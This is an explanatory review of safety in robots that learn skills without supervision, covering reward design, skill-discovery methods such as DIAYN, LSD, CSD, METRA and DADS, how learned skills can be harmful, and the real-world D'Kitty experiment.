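# Safety of robots that learn skills without supervision

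## How a robot learns skills, and where human effort goes

Robots that learn skills without supervision acquire many movements by trial and error, without anyone describing them beforehand. The field grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. Ordinarily, a person decides how to score each task. Unsupervised skill discovery instead uses a general score for variety, so the robot learns a set of movements that nobody picked. How safe those movements are depends on which parts of the work people still do. The human work is easiest to see in methods where people do most of it.

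### A four-legged robot learns to walk

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) used no simulator to train the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk. Fifty times a second, the software reads the robot's state: the angles of its eight motors, the tilt of its body and how fast that tilt is changing. Because the hardware responds with a delay, the team added the last five readings and commands to the state, making 112 numbers in all. The software then issues an action, which is a target swing and extension for each leg. The policy, the learned function that turns the state into the action, is a neural network. Its initial settings are random, so the first movements are jerky and useless.

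A reward function is a rule that scores each step the robot takes. The robot acts for up to ten seconds, or until it falls, while cameras track how far it travels and a computer stores every step with its score. From these records a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. The training program shifts the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, keeps some randomness so the robot still tries alternatives, and sends the new policy back to the robot.

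The Minitaur walked at 0.32 metres per second after about 400 attempts over two hours. Those attempts took 160,000 control steps, or about 53 minutes of movement, so the robot was not walking for more than half of the session.

Most teams now do the trial and error in simulation, where a fall does no damage. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy on 4,096 simulated copies of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog, for about three hours on one graphics card, then put it on the real machine with no further training. The robot stumbled under three kicks, each harder than the last, but never fell completely.

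Such transfers used to fail often, and they still need work. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, point out that real motors heat up, signals arrive late and robot feet are soft, while most simulators treat contact as rigid. In an early success, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018, *Sim-to-Real*) modelled the motors and delays more accurately and randomly varied the simulated physics, so that the policy could not rely on one exact version of it. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz combined both methods, varying friction and mass, shoving the simulated robots every 10 to 15 seconds, and training a separate network on recordings from the real joints to reproduce the motors' behaviour. Simulation keeps the dangerous part of learning off the hardware, but any effect the simulator leaves out is not tested until the real robot encounters it.

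### Why a walking reward is hard to write

The wish behind the Minitaur experiment fits in two words: walk forward. The reward that Haarnoja and colleagues wrote for it was

$$r = 1.0\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) - 0.05\,|\ddot{a}_t| - 0.5\,|\phi| - 1.0\sum_{i=1,2}\max(-0.3 - q_i,\ 0)$$

where *x* is the robot's position along the track, *ä* the acceleration of its joint commands, *φ* its sideways roll, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ the angles of its front legs in radians. Only the first term expresses the wish. The acceleration term discourages jerky motion. The other two are patches for common failures: the robot rolled too far to one side, or folded its front legs under its body.

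A robot can gain distance by throwing itself forward, so distance alone does not define walking. In the simulated version of the task, "diving forward" was a common cause of falls, and the team's algorithm escaped this behavior only by keeping its actions varied. Ha, Lee and colleagues report that a simulated humanoid rewarded for forward motion often glides along with its joints vibrating at high frequency, which no real motor could copy.

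Even professionally maintained rewards have such loopholes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports on 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The only two raters were members of the research team, but the team also tested the reward without relying on their judgment. It scripted one controller that hops while facing backwards and another that rocks in place, and both reached comparable scores.

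Engineers respond by adding terms to the reward. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's reward has nineteen, five that add points and fourteen that subtract them, with weights from 0.00002 on foot force to 100 on joints that pass their limits. Some terms address earlier failures. One discourages the robot from scraping its lower legs along the ground when it walks backwards. Writing and tuning these terms is called reward design, and Ha, Lee and colleagues find no general rules for it. The procedure is the same in autonomous driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), all eight teams that described their process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. Language models now write and revise many rewards, but something still has to judge whether the resulting behaviour is what people intended.

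### The rest of the human work

Demonstrations can replace part of the reward. A person steers the robot through a task, or a team records an animal's gait and rewards the robot for matching it. This saves tuning but creates other work. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) notes that each behaviour needs its own data and that the animal's body differs from the robot's. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also lists curricula as a source of human effort. A curriculum is a sequence of training conditions that grows harder as the robot improves.

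Human effort also goes into resets, which return the robot or its surroundings to a starting condition so that training can continue. A simulator resets instantly, but in a laboratory somebody has to do it by hand. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes two projects that stopped after fewer than 1,000 trials, when the people doing the resets began to have back pain. In one, they carried a walking robot back each time it reached the end of a five-metre workspace. In the other, they repeatedly put a hockey puck back in front of a robot's stick.

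The same review describes the usual arrangement as one operator watching one robot, ready to stop it when it becomes unsafe. People also make repairs and install the measuring equipment that a reward depends on, such as a motion sensor on a door that the robot must learn to open. Wear on a gripper's fingers cut one grasping policy's performance by 5% in as few as 800 grasps, and some walking policies stopped working within weeks because the robot had changed.

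Resets also affect what a robot learns, because a person who puts an object back in varied places is deciding which starting positions the robot must be able to handle. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) removed resets from a simulated task in which a robotic hand moves an object to a target. The object stayed close to the target during training, and the finished policy did badly from other starting positions, probably because it had hardly practised from them. To provide variety without a person, they added a second policy that keeps pushing the system into unfamiliar states.

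Several recent systems automate parts of this labour:

- *ENPIRE* (2026) has coding agents, language models that write and run software, produce the reset routines. One routine pulls a graphics card back out of a motherboard so that the arm can practise inserting it again.
- *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays a segment of a single human demonstration when the arm gets stuck, where earlier methods relied on an operator to steer it free.
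- *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes an earlier project in which a second robot acts as teacher and supplies resets, rewards and physical protection to a humanoid.

Practice still takes robot time, causes wear and requires human attention. According to *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), earlier methods for choosing what a robot should practise next never fully accounted for these demands. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that researchers record human resets, fallback behaviours and blocked actions alongside the learning itself. That seems a minimum, because without those counts readers can't tell whether a robot that "learned by itself" practised unattended or with a person helping.

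### Skills, repertoires and the word "unsupervised"

The Minitaur's policy did one thing, but a policy can do many if it receives an extra input, usually written *z*, alongside the robot's state. A skill is the repeatable behaviour that the policy produces for one value of *z*, and a skill repertoire is the set of skills the robot has learned and can call on. This follows the definition that Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), where they trained simulated robots with no task reward. Cui and colleagues used 100 values of *z* for a Unitree A1, another robot dog. One value might produce a slow sideways shuffle and another a crouch. The values have no meaning before training, and people find out what each one does by running the policy with it.

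The robot learns from an intrinsic reward, a score computed from its own experience. In both projects, the score is high when another network can identify from the robot's motion which *z* is in use. Later, a person or a program gives the robot a downstream task, such as reaching a doorway, and solves it by choosing or combining the learned skills.

Writers call such robots "unsupervised", but they use the word, and neighbours such as "autonomous", for three separate things.

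When a robot learns without a task reward, people don't score its progress on any particular job, but they may still write other rewards. Cui and colleagues used six hand-weighted penalties, for vertical bouncing, body rotation, motor torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of command and collisions. They also chose what the variety score would measure, and in one version that choice worked badly. The score rose faster than in the other versions, but most of the skills consisted of standing still in different poses.

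When a robot learns without demonstrations, nobody shows it what to do. The Minitaur learned to walk this way, but engineers had written its task reward in detail.

A robot can train with little or no human attention and still depend on work people did beforehand. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a Minitaur robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in the same training run, and a scheduler always picked the direction that led back to the middle of the floor. Two of three training runs on flat ground needed no human intervention, and the third needed two resets. But each direction had its own task reward, and engineers had built a stand-up routine, an overhead rod to keep the cables clear and a filter to smooth the motor commands. They also set limits on body tilt of 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways.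 A tilt beyond those limits is an example of an unsafe state, meaning one the designers have marked as off limits to the robot. Zhu and colleagues likewise left a real three-fingered robot hand to train unattended, after people had supplied images of the finished task.

In unsupervised skill discovery, "unsupervised" means only that the robot learns without a task reward. Engineers may still be in the room with it, and a robot that has a fully specified task may practise alone all night. The distinction matters a lot for safety because a person in the room can press the stop button, while a person who writes a task reward influences what the robot will try.

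### What can go wrong

A robot can do harm while it explores. Early in training, its actions are close to random. Jerky commands can damage its gearboxes, and falls can damage its motors. Protective measures reduce accidents but do not eliminate them. In simulated tests by Ha, Xu and colleagues, a learner with limits on its tilt fell about 40 times before it walked well, while one without them fell more than 100 times.

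A harmful skill can also stay in the repertoire after training ends. Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated robots learned to run, hop and balance, but also to fall over, dive and land on their faces. These count as successes under the variety score because a dive is easy to tell apart from a hop. Unlike a one-time fall during exploration, a learned dive will happen again whenever a later program selects its value of *z*.

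Finally, skills that are safe one at a time can do harm when a program combines them or uses them somewhere new. A robot dog's fast run and sharp turn might each be stable from a standing start, but switching from one to the other at full speed could still tip it over. It is also hard to predict how a skill will work in a new place. Haarnoja and colleagues' policy, trained only on a flat floor, coped with a slope, wooden blocks and steps in all ten repeated tests. But Ha, Xu and colleagues found that a policy trained on flat ground could not walk on a soft mattress or on doormats whose crevices catch the feet. Testing each skill separately on the training floor would miss both kinds of failure.

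It also matters whether the harm falls on the robot, on objects around it, or on people. A fall that breaks a servo motor harms the robot, and its owner pays for the repair. An arm that presses a graphics card into its slot at the wrong angle could crack the motherboard without damaging itself. Harm to people is the most serious and often the hardest to detect from a score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy did well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

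Penalties written to protect a robot offer little help here. All fourteen penalties in Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's reward concern the robot's own commands, posture, joints and contacts, so a child standing in front of the robot would not change any of them until the robot touched the child.

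## The argument that less reward design makes robot skills less predictable

A task reward can produce strange results, but engineers who write one at least know what kind of behaviour to look for. With a reward for variety they seem to lose that knowledge, which is why some researchers expect robots that discover their own skills to be harder to keep safe. In steps, the argument goes like this:

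1. A task reward narrows the range of behaviour a robot learns.
2. A variety reward does not rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour.
3. So designers who use a variety reward cannot list the skills in advance.
4. Some of the skills within the robot's reach are dangerous.
5. So replacing task rewards with a variety reward raises the risk, unless something else narrows the set of skills.

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. The experiments run from DIAYN, named after Eysenbach and colleagues' 2018 paper, through its successors LSD, CSD and METRA, to work published in 2026. Each method has its own formula for variety, and that formula strongly influences which movements appear.

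### A reward for being recognisable

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the choice of skill to determine which states the robot visits. They wanted an observer to recognise the skill from those states and not from the motor commands. They also wanted each skill to act as randomly as it could while staying recognisable. In the notation of information theory, the training maximises

$$F = I(S;Z) + H[A \mid S] - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

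where *S* is the state, *A* the action and *Z* the skill. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Writing each *I* as a difference of entropies makes two terms cancel and leaves

$$F = H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S,Z]$$

The first term is constant, because the program picks skills uniformly at random. The last term is the randomness of each skill's actions, which the learning algorithm already encourages. That leaves the middle term, the uncertainty about which skill is running once someone has seen the state. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the network that guesses which skill is running, called the discriminator, supplies an estimate *q*(*z*|*s*) of the probability that skill *z* produced state *s*. Wrong estimates can only lower the average score, so training against *q* pushes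 up a figure that never exceeds the true one. The reward for each step is then

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of picking that skill in the first place.

If two skills are equally likely, *p*(*z*) is 0.5. When the discriminator is 90% sure of the right skill, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.5, or about 0.59. It would be zero if the discriminator were guessing and 0.69 if it were certain. At 90%, a robot that walks left for one skill and right for the other earns 0.59 per step. If it instead fell to the left for one and to the right for the other, and lay where it landed, it would earn the same reward as long as the discriminator was still 90% sure, because the formula has no term for falling.

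The reward formula can also miss how much force a robot uses. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an observer cannot tell how hard an arm is gripping a cup if the cup does not move. They used this to justify comparing skills by their states, but it also implies that a gentle grip and one that nearly cracks the cup can earn the same reward.

"Diversity Is All You Need" explains an important exception in an appendix. As long as the discriminator does better than chance, the reward is positive on average, so a longer episode earns more. At 0.59 per step, a robot that walks for 1,000 steps collects about 590. If the simulator ends the episode whenever the robot falls, a robot that falls at step 50 collects about 30. The variety reward then discourages falling, but not reliably, and only because a person decided that a fall should end the episode. The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot,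 trains under this rule, and some of its DIAYN skills still fell over immediately.

### Rewards for going far

A discriminator can tell skills apart even when the movements are small, such as a robot bending its knee by ten degrees in one skill and twenty in another. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), who introduced LSD in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, traced this to mutual information, which stays the same when the states are rescaled. Tiny differences are therefore enough, and training tends to produce whichever skills are easiest to learn. When the researchers gave the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, continuous values of *z*, both DIAYN and DADS learned only to hold poses. DADS is a related method that another team used to train D'Kitty, a real walking robot, for 20 hours without a task reward. Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by letting the discriminator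 see only the robot's position on the floor, but then a person is again choosing what kind of skill the robot learns.

LSD pays for distance instead. It maximises the average of

$$(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le \|x - y\|$$

Here φ is a network that maps each state to a point, for example on a plane, and *z* is a direction on that plane. The score is how far the point moves in direction *z* between the first state and the last. Without the constraint, φ could raise the score by placing its points farther apart. With the constraint, no two points can be farther apart than the states they represent, so the policy can raise its score only by changing the state more. If φ's output were the robot's position in metres, a 20-centimetre shuffle in direction *z* would score 0.2 and a 20-metre run would score 20. Since each episode has limited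 time, going farther also means going faster.

With a fixed list of skills, the Ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips. The half-cheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs, learned to run in several postures and to roll forwards and backwards.

Distance can still be the wrong measure for a robot arm, because waving an empty gripper changes the state as much as moving an object does. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, replaced ordinary distance with

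$$d(s,s') = (s'-\mu(s))^{\top}\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,(s'-\mu(s))$$

where μ is the next state that a model expects from the robot's current practice and Σ is the usual spread around it. For a single coordinate, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the expected value. If the gripper's position usually varies by one centimetre, a one-centimetre surprise counts as 1. If an object's position usually varies by a millimetre, the same surprise counts as 100. With this measure, called CSD, a simulated arm learned to push an object around a table although nobody had told it to attend to the object. Once a movement becomes routine, its value drops and training moves on to harder ones. This is useful for learning, but a breakage is also a rare event, and the formula would value it for the same reason.

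METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, developed for robots that learn from camera images, measures distance in time. Two states are as far apart as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. The reward for each step is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(s) - \phi(s')\| \le 1$$

for any two consecutive states. A robot that takes 200 steps to reach a place it could have reached in 50 earns at most 50, assuming that *z* has length one. Lifting a leg and putting it down again earns almost nothing, because the robot finishes where it started. METRA therefore also favours fast travel. From images of 64 by 64 pixels, it was the first such method to discover varied locomotion for a simulated quadruped and a humanoid. With a fixed list of skills, it also found backflips and motionless postures.

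These rewards can favour safe behaviour by accident. A robot lying on its side usually covers little ground, so LSD and METRA tend to keep robots on their feet when walking is the quickest way to travel, but they favour rolling when that is quicker.

METRA's reward also doesn't distinguish permanent damage from changes that can be undone. Suppose an arm can knock a cup off a table in ten steps but has no way of putting it back, so the time to return is infinite. METRA's distance is the same in both directions, so it can be no larger than the shorter of the two times, which is ten steps. The reward gives the robot no extra reason to knock the cup over and no reason to avoid it. Park and colleagues list this symmetry as a limitation for settings where many changes are one-way, and note that most changes in their benchmarks were reversible.

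### Does a task reward narrow what a robot learns?

The best numbers on this point come from Eysenbach and colleagues, who scored DIAYN's skills with task rewards the robots had never received in training. On the hopper, standard algorithms trained directly on the task reward score 1,000 to 3,000 points. DIAYN's skills ranged from less than 100, for those that fell over at once, to more than 1,000, for those that hopped or stood for the whole episode. Skills that dived backwards scored in between. On the half-cheetah, algorithms trained on the task reward score 1,000 to 5,000 points, while DIAYN's skills included backflips and nose-first flops that scored about −100.

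The narrowing does occur, at least on that measure. However, the benchmark scores mostly reflect forward progress, and nobody scored the same skills for safety.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe the difference in terms of what designers fix beforehand. Some rules fix the content of a robot's behaviour, while general heuristics fix only its form and leave open which goals it will set and which abilities it will acquire. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that a fixed reward gives people a basis for prediction, since they can expect high-scoring behaviour to be more common than low-scoring behaviour.

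Their paper is mainly about agents built on language models and applies only partly to skill discovery. They define an open-ended system as one that always goes on to produce something harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. A repertoire of 50 DIAYN skills does not meet this definition, because it stops growing when training ends. CSD comes closer during training, because its reward keeps shifting towards whatever is difficult for the robot.

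One reply is that hand-written rewards produce surprises too, as the diving Minitaur showed. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dirt it collects. It might puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt forever.

The reply is correct that task rewards can fail badly. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because a task reward produces one policy for engineers to inspect, and they know what that policy was meant to do. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that the score in ordinary training is close to a translation of the designer's aim, while in open-ended search it is more like a guess about what might eventually lead there. They expect such indirect control to be harder. The size of the difference is unknown because none of the experiments from DIAYN to METRA trained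 the same robot with and without a task reward and counted the harmful behaviours.

### What designers can foresee

Designers cannot list the exact skills in advance, as the argument claims, but they can often predict the general kind. LSD's designers did not specify the Ant's two flips. They did have good reason to expect travelling skills from a reward for distance, and LSD mainly learned those when *z* took continuous values. A trial run improves the prediction, since Eysenbach and colleagues found that restarting DIAYN with different random numbers made no noticeable difference to the skills.

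Small design choices strongly affect these predictions. The Ant jumped and walked along curves in the original DIAYN experiments, which used a fixed list of skills, but stood still in different poses when the LSD team gave DIAYN continuous skills. Cui and colleagues measured a similar effect on a simulated Unitree A1. They ran each of 100 skills for 20 seconds and recorded the share of the robot's possible speeds, rotations and tilts that the whole set covered. Coverage ranged from 22.2% to 49.6% when they changed only the discriminator's inputs, and rose to 58.7% when they used three discriminators, one each for velocities, tilt and the joints.

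A list of skills that engineers make during training can also go out of date. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, a separate team, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), ran the same value of *z* at several stages of METRA's training and got different paths across the floor. The paths differed because the network φ, which gives each *z* its meaning, keeps changing during training. To correct for this, the team relabeled old recordings with whichever *z* best describes them under the current φ. Reviewers therefore have to check the final version of the repertoire, and if the robot keeps learning afterward, their review may no longer match what it does.

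In 600 simulated tests, Eysenbach and colleagues used DIAYN to imitate recorded movements by choosing the skill most likely to have produced each one. The discriminator's confidence was a good guide to how closely the robot would match the recording, and they suggest that in a safety-critical setting a user could decline tasks where confidence is low. However, this would not screen out dangerous movements that the robot copies well, such as a face-plant, which DIAYN imitated successfully.

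### How dangerous are the skills?

The simulated robots learned movements that could damage real robots. A backflip puts far more load on a leg than a step does, and a fall onto the face could break a camera. The evidence that learned skills could damage objects is less direct, because CSD's arm pushed things around a table but none of them could break. There is no direct evidence of harm to people, because none of these simulations contained a person.

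*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes how a robot that explores whatever it finds interesting in a home or office could search a personal bag, break fragile things while handling them or enter a forbidden room. These examples are hypothetical, and only the broken objects involve physical damage. The robot could do all of this with ordinary movements. It can enter a forbidden room just by walking, so removing unusual skills such as backflips would not keep it out.

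Once trained on a sensible task, a controller will seldom select a dangerous skill. But while learning, it has to try the skills to find out which ones work, so a controller that learns on a real robot may perform the dangerous ones.

### What the theory of exploration adds

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much stronger claim about a different kind of learner. Their agent collects reward and must eventually do as well as the best possible policy from wherever it is, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They also assume that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Under those conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction,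 the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself, an outcome they call incapacitation.

The proof first shows that an agent that must do well in every possible environment will try every sequence of actions infinitely often. If it gave up on a sequence after a thousand attempts, it could be in an environment that looks exactly like the real one so far but pays the maximum reward forever after attempt 1,001. The agent would miss that reward, so it has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every later attempt. If one sequence destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

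The theorem does not prove that self-taught robots will wreck themselves, because skill discovery does not meet its conditions. DIAYN and METRA have no guarantee that holds in every possible environment, and their training stops. DIAYN also falls far short of trying everything, and sometimes learns to stand still.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. This holds in a simulator because the simulator can be reset. On a real robot, the assumption fails when a gearbox cracks, so a method that worked well with resets may not work without them.

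Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The guarantee depends on having a capable mentor that people can trust not to do anything disastrous. Relying on a mentor also brings back much of the human work that skill discovery was meant to save.

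Ecoffet and colleagues pose the problem in a form closer to robotics. They ask whether a search can find good behaviours without ever testing catastrophic ones, and they suggest a simple benchmark in which the search must discover as many new policies as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. This is difficult because a learner normally finds out that a behaviour is bad by trying it. Later work on AMBIDEX, a two-armed robot trained to avoid unsafe states, addresses a version of this problem.

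### Throwing the bad skills away

If dangerous skills appear in simulation, engineers can remove them before the physical robot moves. This is a good solution when the list of skills is short and fixed. Cui and colleagues' 100 skills, at 20 seconds each, make 33 minutes of footage, which one person could easily watch. Removing a skill requires no retraining, because the controller just stops using that value of *z*. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested that people could select among learned skills.

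Reviewing a robot's skills can take much longer in other settings. METRA described the simulated quadruped's skills with four continuous numbers. Trying ten values of each gives 10,000 combinations and about 56 hours of footage at 20 seconds apiece, and a dangerous skill could still lie between the values tested. Checking sequences of skills would take even longer. In one DIAYN experiment, a controller picked a new skill for the half-cheetah every ten steps. With 50 skills to choose from, five choices in a row allow more than 300 million sequences. Software can screen these for harms such as falls or collisions, but only for the kinds that somebody thought to define.

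The simulator may also be wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks of open-ended search to come from policies that fail when people move them from simulation to the real world. If a robot learns on its own hardware instead, it has already performed a bad skill by the time anyone can delete that skill.

Defenders of variety can also argue that a large repertoire of skills makes a robot safer, because if one gait fails on gravel, another may work. DIAYN rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can, which Eysenbach and colleagues expect to make skills less sensitive to disturbances. By combining skills, their half-cheetah robot learned to jump hurdles and their Ant robot learned to visit a series of waypoints. Methods without a repertoire did poorly on both tasks.

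A robot can learn many skills without each one being dependable. Park, Oh and colleagues trained a METRA policy that always started from the same point. When they moved the starting point, the same values of *z* no longer produced the same paths, because the policy's input included its absolute position and it had come to depend on it. They made the skills more consistent by filtering the input to remove information that φ already captures, such as location. Cui and colleagues prepared their skills for a real A1 in the usual way, by randomising the simulated physics. In both projects, the robustness came from deliberate engineering that would also have helped a robot with a single skill.

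### What else could narrow the set?

The argument's conclusion holds only if nothing else narrows the set of skills. In practice, something else nearly always does, and a person usually supplies it.

The simplest method is to restrict the discriminator's input. When Eysenbach and colleagues limited it to the Ant's centre of mass, the robot learned skills that moved its body around and worked better for navigation. This narrows the kind of skill learned but has no direct connection with safety, because a robot can move its centre of mass by walking or by throwing itself at a wall.

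Penalties are more direct, and their strength depends on the weights. In Cui and colleagues' reward, a perfectly recognisable skill earns log 100, or about 4.6, per step, and each collision subtracts 1. A skill that collides once at every step can therefore still earn 3.6, more than a collision-free skill that the discriminators identify with less than about 37% confidence. When two skills are equally recognisable, the one with fewer collisions scores higher, so the penalty does rank safe above unsafe to some extent, but it doesn't rule collisions out.

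Baldassarre and colleagues would narrow the set by giving the robot a "purpose", a statement of what its designers or users want, such as sorting fruit or not hurting people. The robot stores this as a "desire" and uses it to choose what to explore in each new place. Designers can build in the desire, or the robot can learn it from a user. The framework leaves two hard problems open. Somebody has to make sure that the robot's desire matches the person's purpose, and the robot has to work out what the desire requires in a room it has never seen. For example, a robot that is meant not to break things needs to know which things are fragile.

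Van Lier and colleagues doubt that any such method can work completely, partly because people disagree about values and change them. They would instead ask whether the remaining risk is limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare this to a playground, where designers cannot stop children from falling but can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. The equivalent for a robot would be a light body, weak motors or a fenced-off floor. None of these requires predicting the robot's skills, so they are attractive when prediction is poor. But they also limit what the robot can do, since a robot too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift a patient or carry a crate.

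### Has anyone been hurt?

The papers on DIAYN, LSD, CSD and METRA and the 2026 studies that followed them document no injuries to people. Most of the experiments could not have injured anyone because they took place entirely in simulation. Cui and colleagues did run their skills on a real A1 robot, and report that it performed them reliably. A workplace accident is unlikely to appear first in a research paper, so accident or insurance records could still contain a case.

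The evidence of danger in the research literature comes only from laboratories, and most of it from simulations. Few people outside laboratories have been exposed to the risk. Baldassarre and colleagues note that researchers have mostly trained open-ended robots in simplified laboratory settings with little to interact with. According to van Lier and colleagues, the most autonomous kind of open-ended learning is still far from applied robotics, where developers mostly build machines for a specific purpose.

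The absence of injuries over so little exposure is weak evidence of safety. Even if such robots had spent 1,000 hours among people without hurting anyone, the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate would still be about one every 330 hours.

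## D'Kitty: a walking robot trained for 20 hours without a task reward

Almost all skill discovery took place in simulation until 2020, when a team at Google let a real four-legged robot, D'Kitty, discover its own ways of walking. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) gave it no task reward or demonstrations. The paper openly reports how much help the robot needed, which makes it a good test of the argument that robots become more dangerous when people design less of their reward.

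D'Kitty is one of a family of cheap robots that Ahn, Zhu and colleagues designed to withstand trial and error (*ROBEL*, 2019). It has twelve motors, costs about $4,200 and takes six hours to build. ROBEL also includes a hand-written reward for walking to a target. At every time step, it subtracts 4 points for each metre still to go, adds up to 2 for facing the target and up to 1 for standing upright, and gives bonuses for getting close and facing the right way. It subtracts 500 points for a fall. Sharma's team dropped this reward but kept its definition of a fall, a tilt of more than about 25 degrees.

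### Rewarding skills with predictable results

The team's method, off-DADS, is a faster version of DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills), which Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, had tested in simulation. DIAYN rewards a robot when an observer can tell from its state which skill is running. DADS works in the other direction and rewards the robot when someone who knows the skill could predict its next state. The training maximises

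$$I(s';z\mid s) = H(s'\mid s) - H(s'\mid s,z)$$

where *s* is the current state, *s′* the next state and *z* the skill. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know which skill is running. It is high when different skills take the robot to different places. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the skill is known, and it is low when a skill does the same thing every time.

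The same quantity is the average of

$$\log \frac{p(s'\mid s,z)}{p(s'\mid s)}$$

Nobody can calculate either probability, because that would require an exact description of the robot and the floor. The team therefore trains a network on the robot's own records to estimate the upper one. This network, the skill-dynamics model, gives *q*(*s′*|*s*,*z*), an estimate of how likely each next state is under a given skill. For the lower probability, the program draws *L* skills at random and averages the model's estimates for them. The reward for one step is then

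$$r = \log \frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s'\mid s,z_i)} + \log L$$

Adding log *L* turns the sum in the fraction into an average. The reward is therefore the logarithm of a simple ratio: how likely the movement is under the current skill, compared with a typical random skill. D'Kitty's training used *L* = 100. The values of *q* in these examples are invented:

| What the robot does | *q* under the current skill | Sum of *q* over 100 random skills | Reward |
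|---|---|---|---|
| Steps north, as 25 of the random skills would | 8 | 25 × 8 = 200 | log 0.04 + log 100 = 1.39 |
| Stands still, as all 100 would | 8 | 100 × 8 = 800 | log 0.01 + log 100 = 0 |
| Tries to go east, slips and ends up north | 0.2 | 25 × 8 = 200 | log 0.001 + log 100 = −2.30 |

In the first row, the step is four times as likely under the current skill as under the average one, so the reward is log 4, or 1.39. Standing still gets no reward when every skill does it, however predictable it is. The slip lowers the robot's reward because the model did not predict it for that skill.

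The 2020 paper appears to print this formula without the logarithm in front of the fraction. This must be a mistake, because log *L* would then be a fixed bonus and no reward could fall below 4.6, yet the paper's curve for a simulated robot levels off at about 0.8. The 2019 paper includes the logarithm, and so does the code of layeredrl, a separate software library with a version of DADS.

The reward also relies on an approximation. Using *q* in the numerator can only make the average too low, so raising it is mathematically safe. But using *q* in the denominator can make the average too high, which removes that guarantee, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to the 2019 paper. They kept the approximation because it took little computation and worked well enough in their experiments.

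DADS was too slow for a real robot. It discards each batch of experience after learning from it, so one simulated four-legged robot needed 16 million steps. Off-DADS reuses old experience, which requires two corrections. It recalculates the reward for each old step with the latest model, because the model has changed since the robot took that step. When it trains the model, it also gives more weight to old actions that the current policy is likely to choose, with weights limited to between 0.1 and 10. In simulation, reusing experience cut the number of steps needed by up to a factor of four.

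### Two meanings of "predictable"

In descriptions of DADS, "predictable" refers to the result of a skill. After training, the model can estimate where the robot will be if it runs a certain value of *z*. In the 2019 experiments, a simulated Ant robot followed much the same path each time it repeated a DADS skill, while its path varied more when it repeated a DIAYN skill. A second controller learned to steer the Ant to a goal by choosing among DADS skills, but failed with DIAYN skills.

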